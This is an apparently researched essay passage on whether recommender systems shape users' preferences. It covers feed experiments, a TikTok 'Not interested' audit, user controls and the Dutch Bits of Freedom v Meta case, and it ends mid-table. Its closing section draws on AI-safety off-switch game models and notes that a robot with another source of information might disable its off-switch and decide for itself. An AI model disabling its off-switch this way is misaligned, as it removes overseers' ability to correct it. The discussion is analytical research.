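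Opinions and follows are also different from preferences about content. A person can change their mind about Zelensky after reading new arguments and still want the same mix of football, jokes and news. A follow is closer to a content preference, because it is a request for more posts from an account. But people can only follow accounts they have heard of. Someone who had always enjoyed combative political commentary might follow an activist after the algorithm showed them one, with no change in taste. The researchers would have had to ask people what they wanted to see, before and after the experiment, to distinguish discovery from a shaped preference.

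### Switching off on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X experiment, the best-known test of a feed algorithm was a study of the 2020 US election by Princeton political scientist Andrew Guess, with other academics and researchers from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), it involved about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. The team moved a random sample of them to a chronological feed for three months and left the rest on the platforms' usual algorithms.

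Users on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. The share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. But affective polarization, views on political issues and knowledge of the election did not change significantly.

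The experiment only took the algorithm away from people who already used the platforms, as did the switching-off half of the X experiment, which also found no effect on attitudes. Guess and his colleagues would have found the same result if Facebook's algorithm had changed its users years earlier and the change had lasted, or if it had never changed anyone. The result therefore doesn't show that feed algorithms have no effect on political attitudes, though people often cite it as evidence of that.

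Cunningham (2023) worked out how large an effect the study could have missed. He looked at three Meta experiments together, which tested a chronological feed, a feed without reshared posts and a feed with less content from like-minded sources. In all three, the estimated effect on affective polarization was below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03. The surveys took place after about six weeks of treatment on average. Over the previous 40 years, affective polarization in the United States had grown by about 1.1 standard deviations.

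Cunningham argues that comparing 0.03 with 1.1 makes the effect of social media look misleadingly small, because the experiments changed one person's feed at a time, for weeks instead of years, while that person's friends and family carried on as before. He roughly estimates that social media's aggregate effect could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment would measure. An undetected effect of 0.03 would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6, a substantial part of the rise. The multiplier is little more than an informed guess, and Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause. Polarization in the United States was growing for two decades before social media existed, and many other countries have seen no similar increase.

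Milli and colleagues add that the Meta design can't capture changes in what people post. If ranking by engagement rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and those posts will also reach users on a chronological feed. Iyer mentions that participants on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic, a related limit that the researchers acknowledged.

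The Meta study makes it unlikely that a few weeks without the algorithm changes the average user's feelings about the parties by more than a few hundredths of a standard deviation. It provides much less evidence about how those feelings arose.

Changing a feed can affect affective polarization if the change targets it. In an experiment on X during the 2024 election campaign, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite it as evidence that reranking can affect polarization, even though their own experiment did not. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also distinguishes targeting animosity from adjusting the ideological mix, but cautions that the researchers measured short-term effects in the most heated phase of the campaign. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues,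 people also felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets chosen by the algorithm than after reading those from the chronological feed. They reported these feelings straight after each tweet, so the feelings may have passed within minutes.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

The X and Meta experiments changed which of two feeds people used. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed the recommendations themselves. They built a YouTube-like site, filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four studies.

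In the first three studies, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Half got balanced recommendations, with two videos on each side of the issue, while for the others, three of the four agreed with the video they had just watched. Liberals and conservatives began with a video that matched their views, and moderates began with a liberal or conservative one at random. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before the session and immediately after it.

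People given slanted recommendations watched a more one-sided selection of videos. The share of liberal videos chosen rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. But these shifts are weak evidence that people's tastes changed. Liu and colleagues calculate that random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points, because the slanted list contained more videos from one side.

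Opinions hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the smallest shift each study could reliably detect was between 0.02 and 0.04. Most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the two minimum-wage studies, where slanted recommendations shifted conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

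The videos were probably at least somewhat persuasive. Among moderates who received slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. In the fourth study, the researchers assigned fixed sequences of videos on the minimum wage, and some sequences became steadily more extreme. The direction of the sequence had a modest effect on moderates, but making the videos steadily more extreme had none.

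These results make it unlikely that a single session of one-sided recommendations greatly changes most people's opinions on these two issues. The sessions averaged 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with ordinary use. Liu and colleagues say they can't exclude effects that build up over months or years, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. The recommendations also did not depend on a participant's viewing history, so the experiment did not test a recommender that learns how to change a particular user, which is what worries researchers who simulate preference shifts.

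The X experiment lasted about seven weeks and found a modest shift in opinion, so the two results are compatible. The experiments also differed in platform, issues and participants, so duration alone may not explain the different results.

### Four weeks without Facebook

A feed might also change how much people want to use the platform, which is closer to a preference for content than their opinions are. Economists have studied this desire, and they call a product habit-forming if using it now increases the desire to use it later. Habit formation is a preference shift in the strict sense, and Kleinberg and colleagues left it out of their model of the two-part user.

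Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks ending just after the 2018 US midterm elections. They first asked 2,743 users for the lowest payment they would accept. The researchers had already fixed an offer, and participants would be paid that amount to deactivate only if it was higher than the price they named, so their best strategy was to answer honestly. Among the 61% who named a price below $102, the researchers randomly offered some people $102 and the rest nothing.

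Deactivating Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day, much of which people spent offline. Their reported well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, and about 80% said the break had been good for them. Most went back to Facebook afterward, but several weeks later the group that had deactivated was using the app for about 11 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 22%. Nine weeks after the experiment, 5% still had their accounts deactivated.

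The researchers also measured how much people wanted Facebook by asking how much money they would accept to give it up for four weeks. After the sample was weighted to match the average American user, the median price was $100 and the mean was $180. To find out whether a break would change these valuations, they asked everyone twice for a price for weeks five to eight, first at the start of the experiment, before anyone had deactivated, and again after the first four weeks.

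Suppose the control group's price for weeks five to eight fell by $2 between the two occasions and the deactivated group's price fell by $16. The control group's fall would reflect only the passage of time, so living without Facebook would account for the remaining $14 of the deactivated group's fall. In the actual data, deactivation reduced the price by up to 14%.

People who had spent a month away still wanted a lot of money to stay away for another. Their use fell by a larger proportion than the price they asked, but the two measure different things. A person can drop the least rewarding 11 minutes of the day and still value the whole account almost as much.

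Allcott and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower use. Facebook may be habit-forming, in which case a month without it weakened the habit. Or people may have learned that they enjoy life without Facebook more than they had expected. Only the first is a change in preference. In the second, people have corrected a mistaken belief about how to get what they always wanted. We can't tell from the fall in price which explanation is right, because people would lower their price if they had learned something, but also if they had failed to foresee that the habit would weaken.

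The sample also left out the people most attached to Facebook, since it included nobody who asked for $102 or more. Deactivation removes friends' posts, groups and event invitations along with the recommender, so the experiment can show that using Facebook as a whole increases later use, but not how much of that effect comes from how Facebook orders posts.

The proposed role of followed accounts implies that leaving a platform should affect political views more than switching to a chronological feed, because people who leave lose the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the Facebook deactivation experiment did reduce an index of political polarization, by 0.16 standard deviations. Cunningham is unconvinced by that index because one component measured exposure, specifically how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's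 point of view. Without this component, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. Views on policy issues did become less polarized, but the two measures of affective polarization showed no significant change. This at least matches the division between issues and party feelings that appeared on X.

### Habit and self-control

A second experiment separated habit from another possible reason for heavy use, that people find it hard to stop. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested two interventions on smartphone users in 2020. The sample was roughly 2,000 American adults, according to their later policy brief of the same name. One intervention paid people to cut their use for a limited time, and the other let them set limits on their future screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

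The payments were a test for habit. If people used these apps only for what they got out of them at the time, their use should have returned to normal as soon as the money stopped, but it stayed lower. In an interview for SIEPR's *Hooked on your smartphone?*, Gentzkow compares this to the way people build up a habit with other addictive things.

The limits tested for self-control problems, since a person who always uses an app exactly as much as they had planned has no reason to restrict themselves in advance. People who could set limits used the apps 22 minutes less a day over 12 weeks, according to REDEF's *Economists know how to break your phone addiction*. The researchers put both results into an economic model and estimated that 31% of social media use comes from self-control problems, meaning that people would not choose that use for themselves in advance.

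The 31% figure is a model's estimate, and it assumes that the wishes that count are the ones people had when planning ahead. That assumption isn't needed for the direct findings that use stayed low after the payments ended and fell when people could set limits.

An override such as a time limit can help with self-control problems because they leave the user's preference intact, whereas habit changes what the user wants. The two are connected because an hour of unplanned viewing tonight increases the desire to watch tomorrow. A brief by the same three economists says that habit formation compounds self-control problems in this way (Brookings, 2026). Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also found that people are inattentive to habit formation and only partly aware of their lack of self-control, so they probably underestimate how much today's use will affect what they want next month.

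The important finding for the objection is that so many people used the limits when offered them. Their habits had presumably been growing for years, but whatever the apps had done to their desire to scroll, these people still wanted to scroll less.

Like the deactivation study, this experiment covered whole apps, and for browsers it included much that no recommender chose. Notifications, endless scrolling and the presence of friends may all contribute to the habit, and how much of it comes from recommendation is still unknown. US courts have begun to consider such features. According to Brookings, the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

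### Displayed ratings and reported liking

The most direct evidence that a recommender can influence taste comes from laboratory experiments. Many shopping and film sites show a predicted rating beside each item, such as four stars out of five. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether these predictions affect how much people say they like the item.

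In two of the three experiments, participants saw a predicted rating for a television programme, watched the programme and then rated it themselves. The researchers had manipulated some of the predictions. People who saw a higher prediction gave higher ratings, even though they had just watched the programme. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for judgements to stay close to a recently seen number.

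The third experiment used jokes, which are short enough for one person to rate many. When the researchers raised or lowered the predictions by different amounts, participants' ratings moved roughly in proportion. The influence was weaker when participants had reason to doubt the system's reliability, which suggests they treated the number as information about the item, since a purely mechanical effect would not depend on the number's source.

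Unlike the political studies, these experiments measured how much people liked specific content. But people's ratings can change while their enjoyment stays the same. A viewer who is unsure whether a programme deserves three stars or four may choose four because the system gave it four. The participants also rated each item immediately, so the experiments didn't test whether they would still have preferred the programme a week later or sought out others like it.

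Even if seeing a prediction changed only the ratings users gave and not their preferences, it would mislead a recommender that learns from those ratings. If the recommender shows a prediction of four stars and this pulls the user's rating towards four, it records the prediction as accurate, even though the rating partly reflects the prediction itself and isn't independent evidence of what the user likes.

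### Which changes are well supported and which last

Evidence on whether recommenders change users is uneven across outcomes, as is evidence on what happens after exposure ends.

| What changes | Evidence that platforms or recommenders change it | After the exposure ends |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Strong for whole apps; the recommender's share is unknown | A temporary cut in use still had an effect weeks later |
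| Accounts followed | One field experiment, on X | Follows stay until the user removes them |
| Opinions on current issues | A modest shift on X; little or none after one session on a copy of YouTube | Switching off did not reverse them, but nobody tracked the same people through both stages |
| Feelings about political parties | Short-term effects from particular posts; none from switching whole feeds on or off | Unknown |
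| Reported liking of an item | Strong in the laboratory | Not measured |
| Taste for a kind of content | No direct test in these experiments | Unknown |

Habits and follows are the changes most likely to outlast the exposure. A user's habits can weaken with disuse, as they seem to have done during the month without Facebook. But the platform stores follows, so an account's posts keep arriving until the user unfollows it, even if they lost interest long ago. Some of what looks like a lasting change in the user may therefore be a lasting change in their settings, which is much easier to undo.

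Gauthier and colleagues could have tested this by removing some participants' new follows when they switched the algorithm off. If those participants' opinions then drifted back, the followed accounts had been sustaining the change; otherwise, the participants had internalized it. No experiment described here made that comparison.

The last row of the table matters most to the objection. The user who joined a video service for cooking lessons and came to want quarrels has changed tastes, and these experiments neither confirm nor rule out that kind of change. Testing for it would require a study that asked people what they wanted from their feeds, assigned them to different recommenders for several months, and asked again at the end and some time after everyone had returned to the same feed.

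## The controls users have and how well they work

In the feed experiments, researchers decided who saw which feed, but users ordinarily have to rely on the controls a platform gives them, from a button that rejects one video to a switch that turns profiling off. These controls act on different parts of the recommender, so they differ in how much of the feed they change and in how easily the user's later behaviour undoes their effect.

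### What each control changes

In the simplest case, rejecting a video removes only that video. A platform can also treat the rejection as evidence about the user and lower its predictions for similar videos. The recommender then combines the rejection with everything else it records about the user, including what they watch later.

A keyword filter removes every item that contains a chosen word, however high the item scores, and nothing the user watches later will weaken it. But it misses items on the same subject that don't use the word. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, point out that many TikTok videos have no hashtags and that some creators use coded terms to escape suppression.

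Deleting the watch history or resetting the feed removes the data the recommender uses to make its predictions. The recommender starts collecting new data immediately, so a user whose tastes it has already shaped will probably rebuild much the same profile.

Other controls change the ranking method. Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, built a film recommender that let people switch from ordinary personalised ranking to a list in which 60% of the films came from varied genres. A non-profiled feed goes further and ignores the user's profile.

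People also improvise their own controls. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), users described lingering on posts to get more like them and following accounts mainly to customise their feeds. Twelve had stopped using an app or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer matched their interests. One man, whose feed had filled with AI content after he watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, stayed away for a while and found less of it when he returned.

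| Control | What it changes | What can weaken or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping or lingering | The evidence about the user's tastes | Later viewing |
| Rejecting an item | That item, and often the scores of similar items | Later viewing |
| Keyword filter | Which items can appear at all | Items that avoid the keyword |
| Deleting history or resetting the feed | The stored evidence | Later viewing, which rebuilds it |
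| Written request | Each item's score | A low weight on the request |
| Non-profiled feed | The ranking method | The user switching back, or an automatic reset |

### "Not interested" on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues tested how well rejecting content works on TikTok's main feed, the For You page. They ran automated accounts on simulated Android phones. Unlike in a study of people, they could copy one account's viewing history to several new accounts and then have each copy behave differently.

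To copy a TikTok account, the researchers recorded the messages the app sends to report what the account has watched, changed them to appear to come from a new account, and sent them to TikTok. In a test, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original account and far more than accounts with no history.

The audit covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. A language model classified each video as on or off topic from its description, hashtags and similar text. Its labels matched those of human raters about 95% of the time, but it missed roughly a fifth of the cooking videos, so the cooking figures are probably too low.

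Each run had three phases of 200 videos.

1. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds.
2. Some copies of this account skipped every video. Others watched the videos on the topic and then marked them "Not interested".
3. For each kind of rejection, one account carried on as before while another went back to watching the topic.

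The feed adapted quickly in the first phase. Cooking made up 44.5% of the videos shown to the cooking account, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. Betting also reached 44.5% and fitness 38%, compared with a baseline of 1.5% for each. A reset therefore might not protect a user for long, because a new account's feed can become strongly personalised within a few hundred videos.

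Skipping videos and using the button both worked in the second phase. In a preliminary test on cooking, the topic filled 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that used the button. The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from the share for accounts with no history. The accounts that used the button had watched the videos first, so the button's effect outweighed that of the viewing.

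The results across all runs were more mixed. A topic counted as having "returned" if the account that resumed watching received significantly more of it than the account that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Button reduced the topic more than skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
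| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Topics returned in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping but in only 5 after "Not interested". The button may affect TikTok's recommendations for longer than skipping does. Accounts that used it may also have seen so few videos on the topic that they had little chance to start watching again. A shortage of videos may also explain why betting, which is rare on TikTok, returned less often than cooking. A comparison with a new account that began watching the topic in the third phase would have shown how much the earlier rejections slowed the return.

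Kaplan and colleagues don't expect real users to get the same results. The accounts in their study always rejected one topic, never liked or followed anything, and didn't develop a new interest to replace the old one. The button is also hard to find, since users have to press and hold the video or open the "Share" menu. People who complain that the button does nothing may be right about their own feeds, because a statistically significant reduction can still leave more of a topic than they wanted.

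Two earlier audits of YouTube suggest that persistence matters. Mozilla (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, studied more than 20,000 volunteers and estimated that "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations. Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts that pressed the same button repeatedly, which removed 88% of the recommendations on the unwanted topic from the home page. The audits measured success differently, and the automated accounts also used the button far more persistently than most people would.

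### When a rejected topic comes back

Kaplan and colleagues call the return of a topic a "relapse", which implies that the user's earlier decision was right. But someone might tire of cooking videos in January, reject them, and want recipes again in March. If the feed didn't adjust to this renewed interest, it would still be based on a preference the user no longer had.

Suppose someone who is trying to stop gambling rejects betting videos for a week and then watches one late at night. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, system 2 rejected the videos and system 1 watched one. If the recommender treats the viewing as a change of mind, it lets an impulse cancel a decision the user made to resist it.

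The viewing data could be the same in both cases. The audit can't distinguish them either, because it used automated accounts, which have no preferences. It does show that watching sometimes outweighs an earlier rejection that the user hasn't withdrawn. TikTok could instead keep a rejection in force until the user cancels it, or ask before bringing a topic back. Asking would help a user who watched on impulse, but it would help less if months of betting videos had changed what the user wanted, because the answer would reflect that change.

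### Requests in ordinary language

Users can reject a video of people quarrelling with a button, but in a written request they can also explain that they object to the quarrelling and would happily watch the same people cook. As described earlier, the CTRL-Rec system adds a term to each item's score for how well the item fits the request.

The main technical problem is cost. A large platform may have billions of items, and a language model can't rate all of them every time someone types a sentence. Carroll and colleagues had a language model rate films against simulated requests, which produced 220,000 examples. They then trained two smaller models to reproduce the ratings. One turns the request into a list of numbers, f, and the other turns each film into a list of the same length, g. The estimated fit is the sum of the products:

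fit ≈ f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + f₃g₃ + …

The system can calculate the films' numbers in advance, so each new request needs only one model call. This makes it practical to apply the request when the system first gathers candidates. A control that only reorders candidates is much weaker. For example, if none of the posts X gathers for a user fits the request, reordering them won't help.

Carroll and colleagues first tested the system in simulation by picking pairs of people from a public database of film ratings and trying to turn one person's recommendations into the other's. When the two people had very different tastes, filters for genre and decade closed most of the gap between the two lists. Adding written requests cut the remaining gap by about 30% to 45%. A language model wrote these requests with access to the target list, whereas real users often don't know exactly which recommendations they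 want.

The researchers then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with the filters alone and eight minutes with both the filters and written requests, and the order varied between people.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Sense of control (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
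| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (out of 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

All the differences were statistically significant except those for effort and films marked "Interested". Carroll and colleagues conclude that the requests did not reduce engagement, although a study of 19 people could miss a modest reduction. The study also measured engagement as interest in a film, which is closer to a stated preference than the watch time or replies that social media platforms count.

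The weight on the request was 0.995. If the two weights add up to 1, as they normally do when a system interpolates between two rankings, predicted engagement had almost no influence on the results. A commercial platform might choose a much lower weight. One participant made her detailed request vaguer because she didn't want exactly what she had asked for. Even people who like written requests may want the recommender to make some of the choices.

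CTRL-Rec partly addresses the objection because users can request something they have never clicked on, such as long documentaries about history, and the system doesn't need to find that wish in the engagement log. But it takes the request as given, whether or not earlier recommendations shaped it.

### How many people use the controls

Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2025 review of industry practice, say existing controls are rarely used. Public usage figures are scarce, and European regulators lack such data too. Fabbri reports in *Ineffective by design* that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research that would cover, among other things, how often people use these options or switch to a non-profiled feed. The share of participants in the X experiment who began on the chronological feed is a poor guide to general use, because all of them were frequent users who had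 agreed to take part in a study.

Low use of the controls is poor evidence that people approve of what they see. When Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, 44% were unaware of the "Not interested" button. Others may have tried a control and noticed no difference, or may be content with their recommendations. People whose tastes have moved toward the feed would also use the controls less, since they have less reason to correct it.

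In a small trial, people used controls that were easy to find. Slokom and Bellogin gave 22 people their film recommender for 53 days and put its settings in plain view. The participants changed settings 248 times, an average of about 11 times each, and told the system at least 79 times not to recommend a film again. They knew they were testing a new system, which probably made them more curious about its settings than ordinary users would be.

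Slokom and Bellogin also conclude that users prefer personalised ranking to the more varied list, because people clicked on 65.37% of the films in the personalised list and 62.07% in the varied one. With 1,867 recommendations in total, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. They also treat clicks as a measure of what people want. How often people chose each mode and how long they stayed with it would have been better evidence of the preference they expressed through the control.

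### What the Digital Services Act requires

Three articles of the EU's Digital Services Act deal with these controls. Article 27 requires online platforms in general to explain the main criteria their recommenders use. Platforms that offer several ranking options must let users choose one and change it at any time, through a control that is directly and easily accessible from the place where the recommendations appear.

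Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling for each of their recommenders. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) explains that a platform with a main feed and a section for short videos needs such an option in both. A search function doesn't count as such an option.

Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Lawyers and designers call these dark patterns. The law's preamble also covers practices that have this effect unintentionally. Piotr Sapiezynski, who worked on the TikTok audit, thinks the ban could apply to rejection buttons. In Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, he argues that a button is a dark pattern if it doesn't do what users are told it does.

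Very large platforms must also hire outside auditors to check their compliance. The accounting firm EY audited Facebook and Instagram for Meta and concluded that the choice of recommender was directly and easily accessible. A Dutch court reached a different conclusion about much of the same interface. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) criticises such audits for overlooking whether users understand the controls and notice any change in their recommendations.

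### Bits of Freedom v Meta

The Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025 on behalf of Dutch users. According to the summons, as summarised in Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), there were about 9.9 million of them on Facebook and 8.2 million on Instagram. Both platforms had offered a chronological feed since 2022, but users of Instagram's Android app had to guess that the option was behind the logo, and Facebook users had to look for it in a separate settings menu.

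Meta also restored its profiled feed each time a user reopened the app, so someone who opened Instagram ten times a day had to switch to the chronological feed ten times. Users of the chronological feed had to return to the profiled one to reach their direct messages.

The District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. According to Golunova's (2025) case note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court found that the option was too hard to reach in several parts of the apps, which breached Article 27. It also found that the resets were a dark pattern under Article 25, because having to repeat the same choice wears people down until they give up.

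The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice of feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app, and to make the feed option that doesn't use profiling easy to find. The orders covered only the Netherlands. Meta had two weeks to comply and faced a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

Part of the court's reasoning bears on the TikTok audit. Fabbri quotes the judge's view that selecting the non-profiled feed takes "an active action on the part of the user", whereas moving between sections of an app is not a deliberate decision to reverse that selection. By the same principle, watching a betting video on TikTok would not withdraw an earlier "Not interested". The comparison is imperfect because watching a video to the end is at least some evidence of interest in it, while opening another section reveals almost nothing about which feed a person wants. The Dutch case also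 concerned the choice between recommenders, not the rejection of topics.

Bits of Freedom wanted the changes in place before the national election on 29 October. The day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until 31 December. Meta had argued that the changes affected the core of its systems and needed testing, as well as approval from Apple and Google. The judges accepted that a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry greater risks. They also noted that the orders were meant to last beyond the election.

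Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users were not due to receive them until mid-March. By the appeal hearing, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that Facebook and Instagram broke the law, saying it would contest that finding in separate proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties in its judgment of 10 March. It upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50.

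Bits of Freedom also argued that the small "v" beside "For you" in Instagram's iPhone app didn't make it clear enough that users had a choice. The judges disagreed because the symbol is a common sign for a drop-down menu.

Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but won't reassess the facts. Meta argues that the issue belongs to the European Commission and other European regulators, not to national courts. Fabbri thinks a decision for Bits of Freedom could influence how courts elsewhere in the EU read Articles 27 and 38, while a decision for Meta could let it restore the old design in the Netherlands.

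In August 2026, while that appeal was pending, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now seemed to be complying with all the orders. The organisation had found this hard to check because Meta often shows different versions of an interface to different groups of users. A tester who still saw the old design couldn't tell whether the cause was an experiment, a bug or a failure to comply.

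Neither side appears to have published figures on how many Dutch users changed feeds. If Meta released weekly figures for the Netherlands and a neighbouring country, researchers could compare them to estimate how much of the earlier reliance on the profiled feed came from the resets and the hidden menus. Any remaining reliance would be harder to interpret, since it could come from a real preference, inertia or habit.

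### How the choice was formed

The Dutch orders protect a choice once the user has made it. The court assumed, according to DLA Piper, that people who select a non-profiled feed have generally thought about it, and on that basis it stopped Meta from undoing their decision. It did not need to consider why some people want that feed and others don't.

The orders protect a user's choice of any recommender, including the choice to keep the profiled feed. A user whose tastes Instagram had changed could now switch to a chronological feed with one tap and stay there, but might well not want to. If they did switch, they would still see posts from any accounts they had followed because of earlier recommendations, as happened on X.

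The courts also did not decide whether Meta may make the chronological feed less convenient by removing functions such as direct messages, because Bits of Freedom had complained about this but had not asked for an order on it. The inconvenience can influence which feed users choose, even when the app saves their choice.

The European Commission has come closer to addressing how platforms influence what users want. In preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026, which Fabbri quotes, it said the company had not adequately assessed the risks of addictive design to users' physical and mental wellbeing. It named highly personalised recommendations among the features that "fuel the user's urge to keep scrolling" and contribute to compulsive use. An urge that grows with use is a preference shift, and a persistent feed setting does not remove it. Meta can still contest the findings, which concern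 its risk assessment and don't measure how much its recommendations have changed what people want.

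## What an override conveys once the user has changed

Even a control with no resets and no hidden menus would convey only what the user wants when they use it. AI safety researchers have modelled a similar situation, in which a machine must decide whether to let a person overrule it, and have quantified the value of the person's choice. Their models describe machines that try to serve one person, so they need some adapting to fit a recommender that optimises engagement.

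### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action. Its goal is to do what is best for its user, but it doesn't know whether the action would help or harm them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the user either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth +2 or −2 to the user with equal probability, and switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking yields 0 on average, and so does switching off. An informed user allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting yields

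½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1

The whole gain from waiting for the user's decision comes from what the user knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the user is rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than its best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Now suppose that influence has led the user to approve in both cases. Waiting yields

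½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0

which is no better than acting without asking. The switch works and the user is free to press it, but their approval no longer depends on whether the action is good for them. The same holds for any user who approves with a fixed probability regardless of the action's value. Waiting for such a user never beats the better of acting and stopping.

Waiting for the user's decision can also be worse than stopping. If the action is harmful three times out of four, waiting is worth 0.5 with an informed user but −1 with a user who approves everything. Partial influence gives values in between. In the original example, where the action is equally likely to be good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 if the user always allows the good action but also allows the bad one 40% of the time.

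The values +2 and −2 here represent the user's unshaped preference. If the recommender's influence has changed what is good for the user as well as what they approve, their approval may be right. "Earlier, present, later or unshaped preferences" covers which preference should set the value.

The game also ends after one decision, whereas a recommender changes people only through repeated contact. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later version, leaves repeated play as an open question. The theorem therefore gives the value of an override at one moment and doesn't cover how months of recommendations might reduce it.

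### What the recommender already knows

A user's choice is informative only if the user knows something that the machine doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which each side sees part of the situation. In one, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which operating system version they have, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The wrong code may fail harmlessly or crash the computer. Asking the user every time is worth 1 on average, but asking only when the code could cause a crash is worth 1.75, because a user who can't see the code sometimes blocks a safe action.

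Garber and colleagues prove that a machine never needs to consult the person if its observations already include everything relevant that the person has observed. A preference that came entirely from the feed would be close to this case. The recommender chose the feed and logged the user's responses, so it could in principle predict the override, which would then give it no new information.

That conclusion assumes a machine that acts in the user's interests. A recommender may correctly predict that someone would reject a post and still show it, because its ranking gives more weight to replies. The override then adds no new information, but it still changes the feed because it is a command as well as evidence. The recommender's influence on the user's preferences makes the override weaker evidence, but its effect as a command depends on how the platform built the control.

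In the off-switch game, the user's choice is also the robot's only source of information about the value of its proposed action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. A recommender always has another source, its engagement log. On TikTok, for example, a user's later viewing sometimes outweighed an earlier "Not interested."

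### A partly shaped target

Many overrides set an amount, such as how much of the feed a topic takes up, and these can be partly right. The following numbers are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose that without the recommender's influence, the user who joined for cooking lessons would want clips of people quarrelling to make up a share of 0.1 of their feed. Engagement is highest at 0.7, so the recommender shows 0.7. Exposure has moved the user's ideal a fraction s of the way towards that figure:

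current ideal = 0.1 + 0.6s

At s = 0.5, a user with a slider picks 0.4. This lowers the feed from 0.6 to 0.3 above the unshaped ideal, removing half the excess. If the harm grows with the square of the excess, it falls from 0.36 to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. In general, a free override removes 1 − s of the excess and 1 − s² of the squared loss.

Using a real control takes effort, because the user has to notice the problem and find the setting. The user feels only the gap between the feed and their current ideal, and that gap is 0.6(1 − s). If using the control is as much trouble as putting up with a gap of 0.15, the user stops using it once s reaches 0.75.

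| Shift s | Current ideal | Felt gap | Share after any override | Squared loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 94% |
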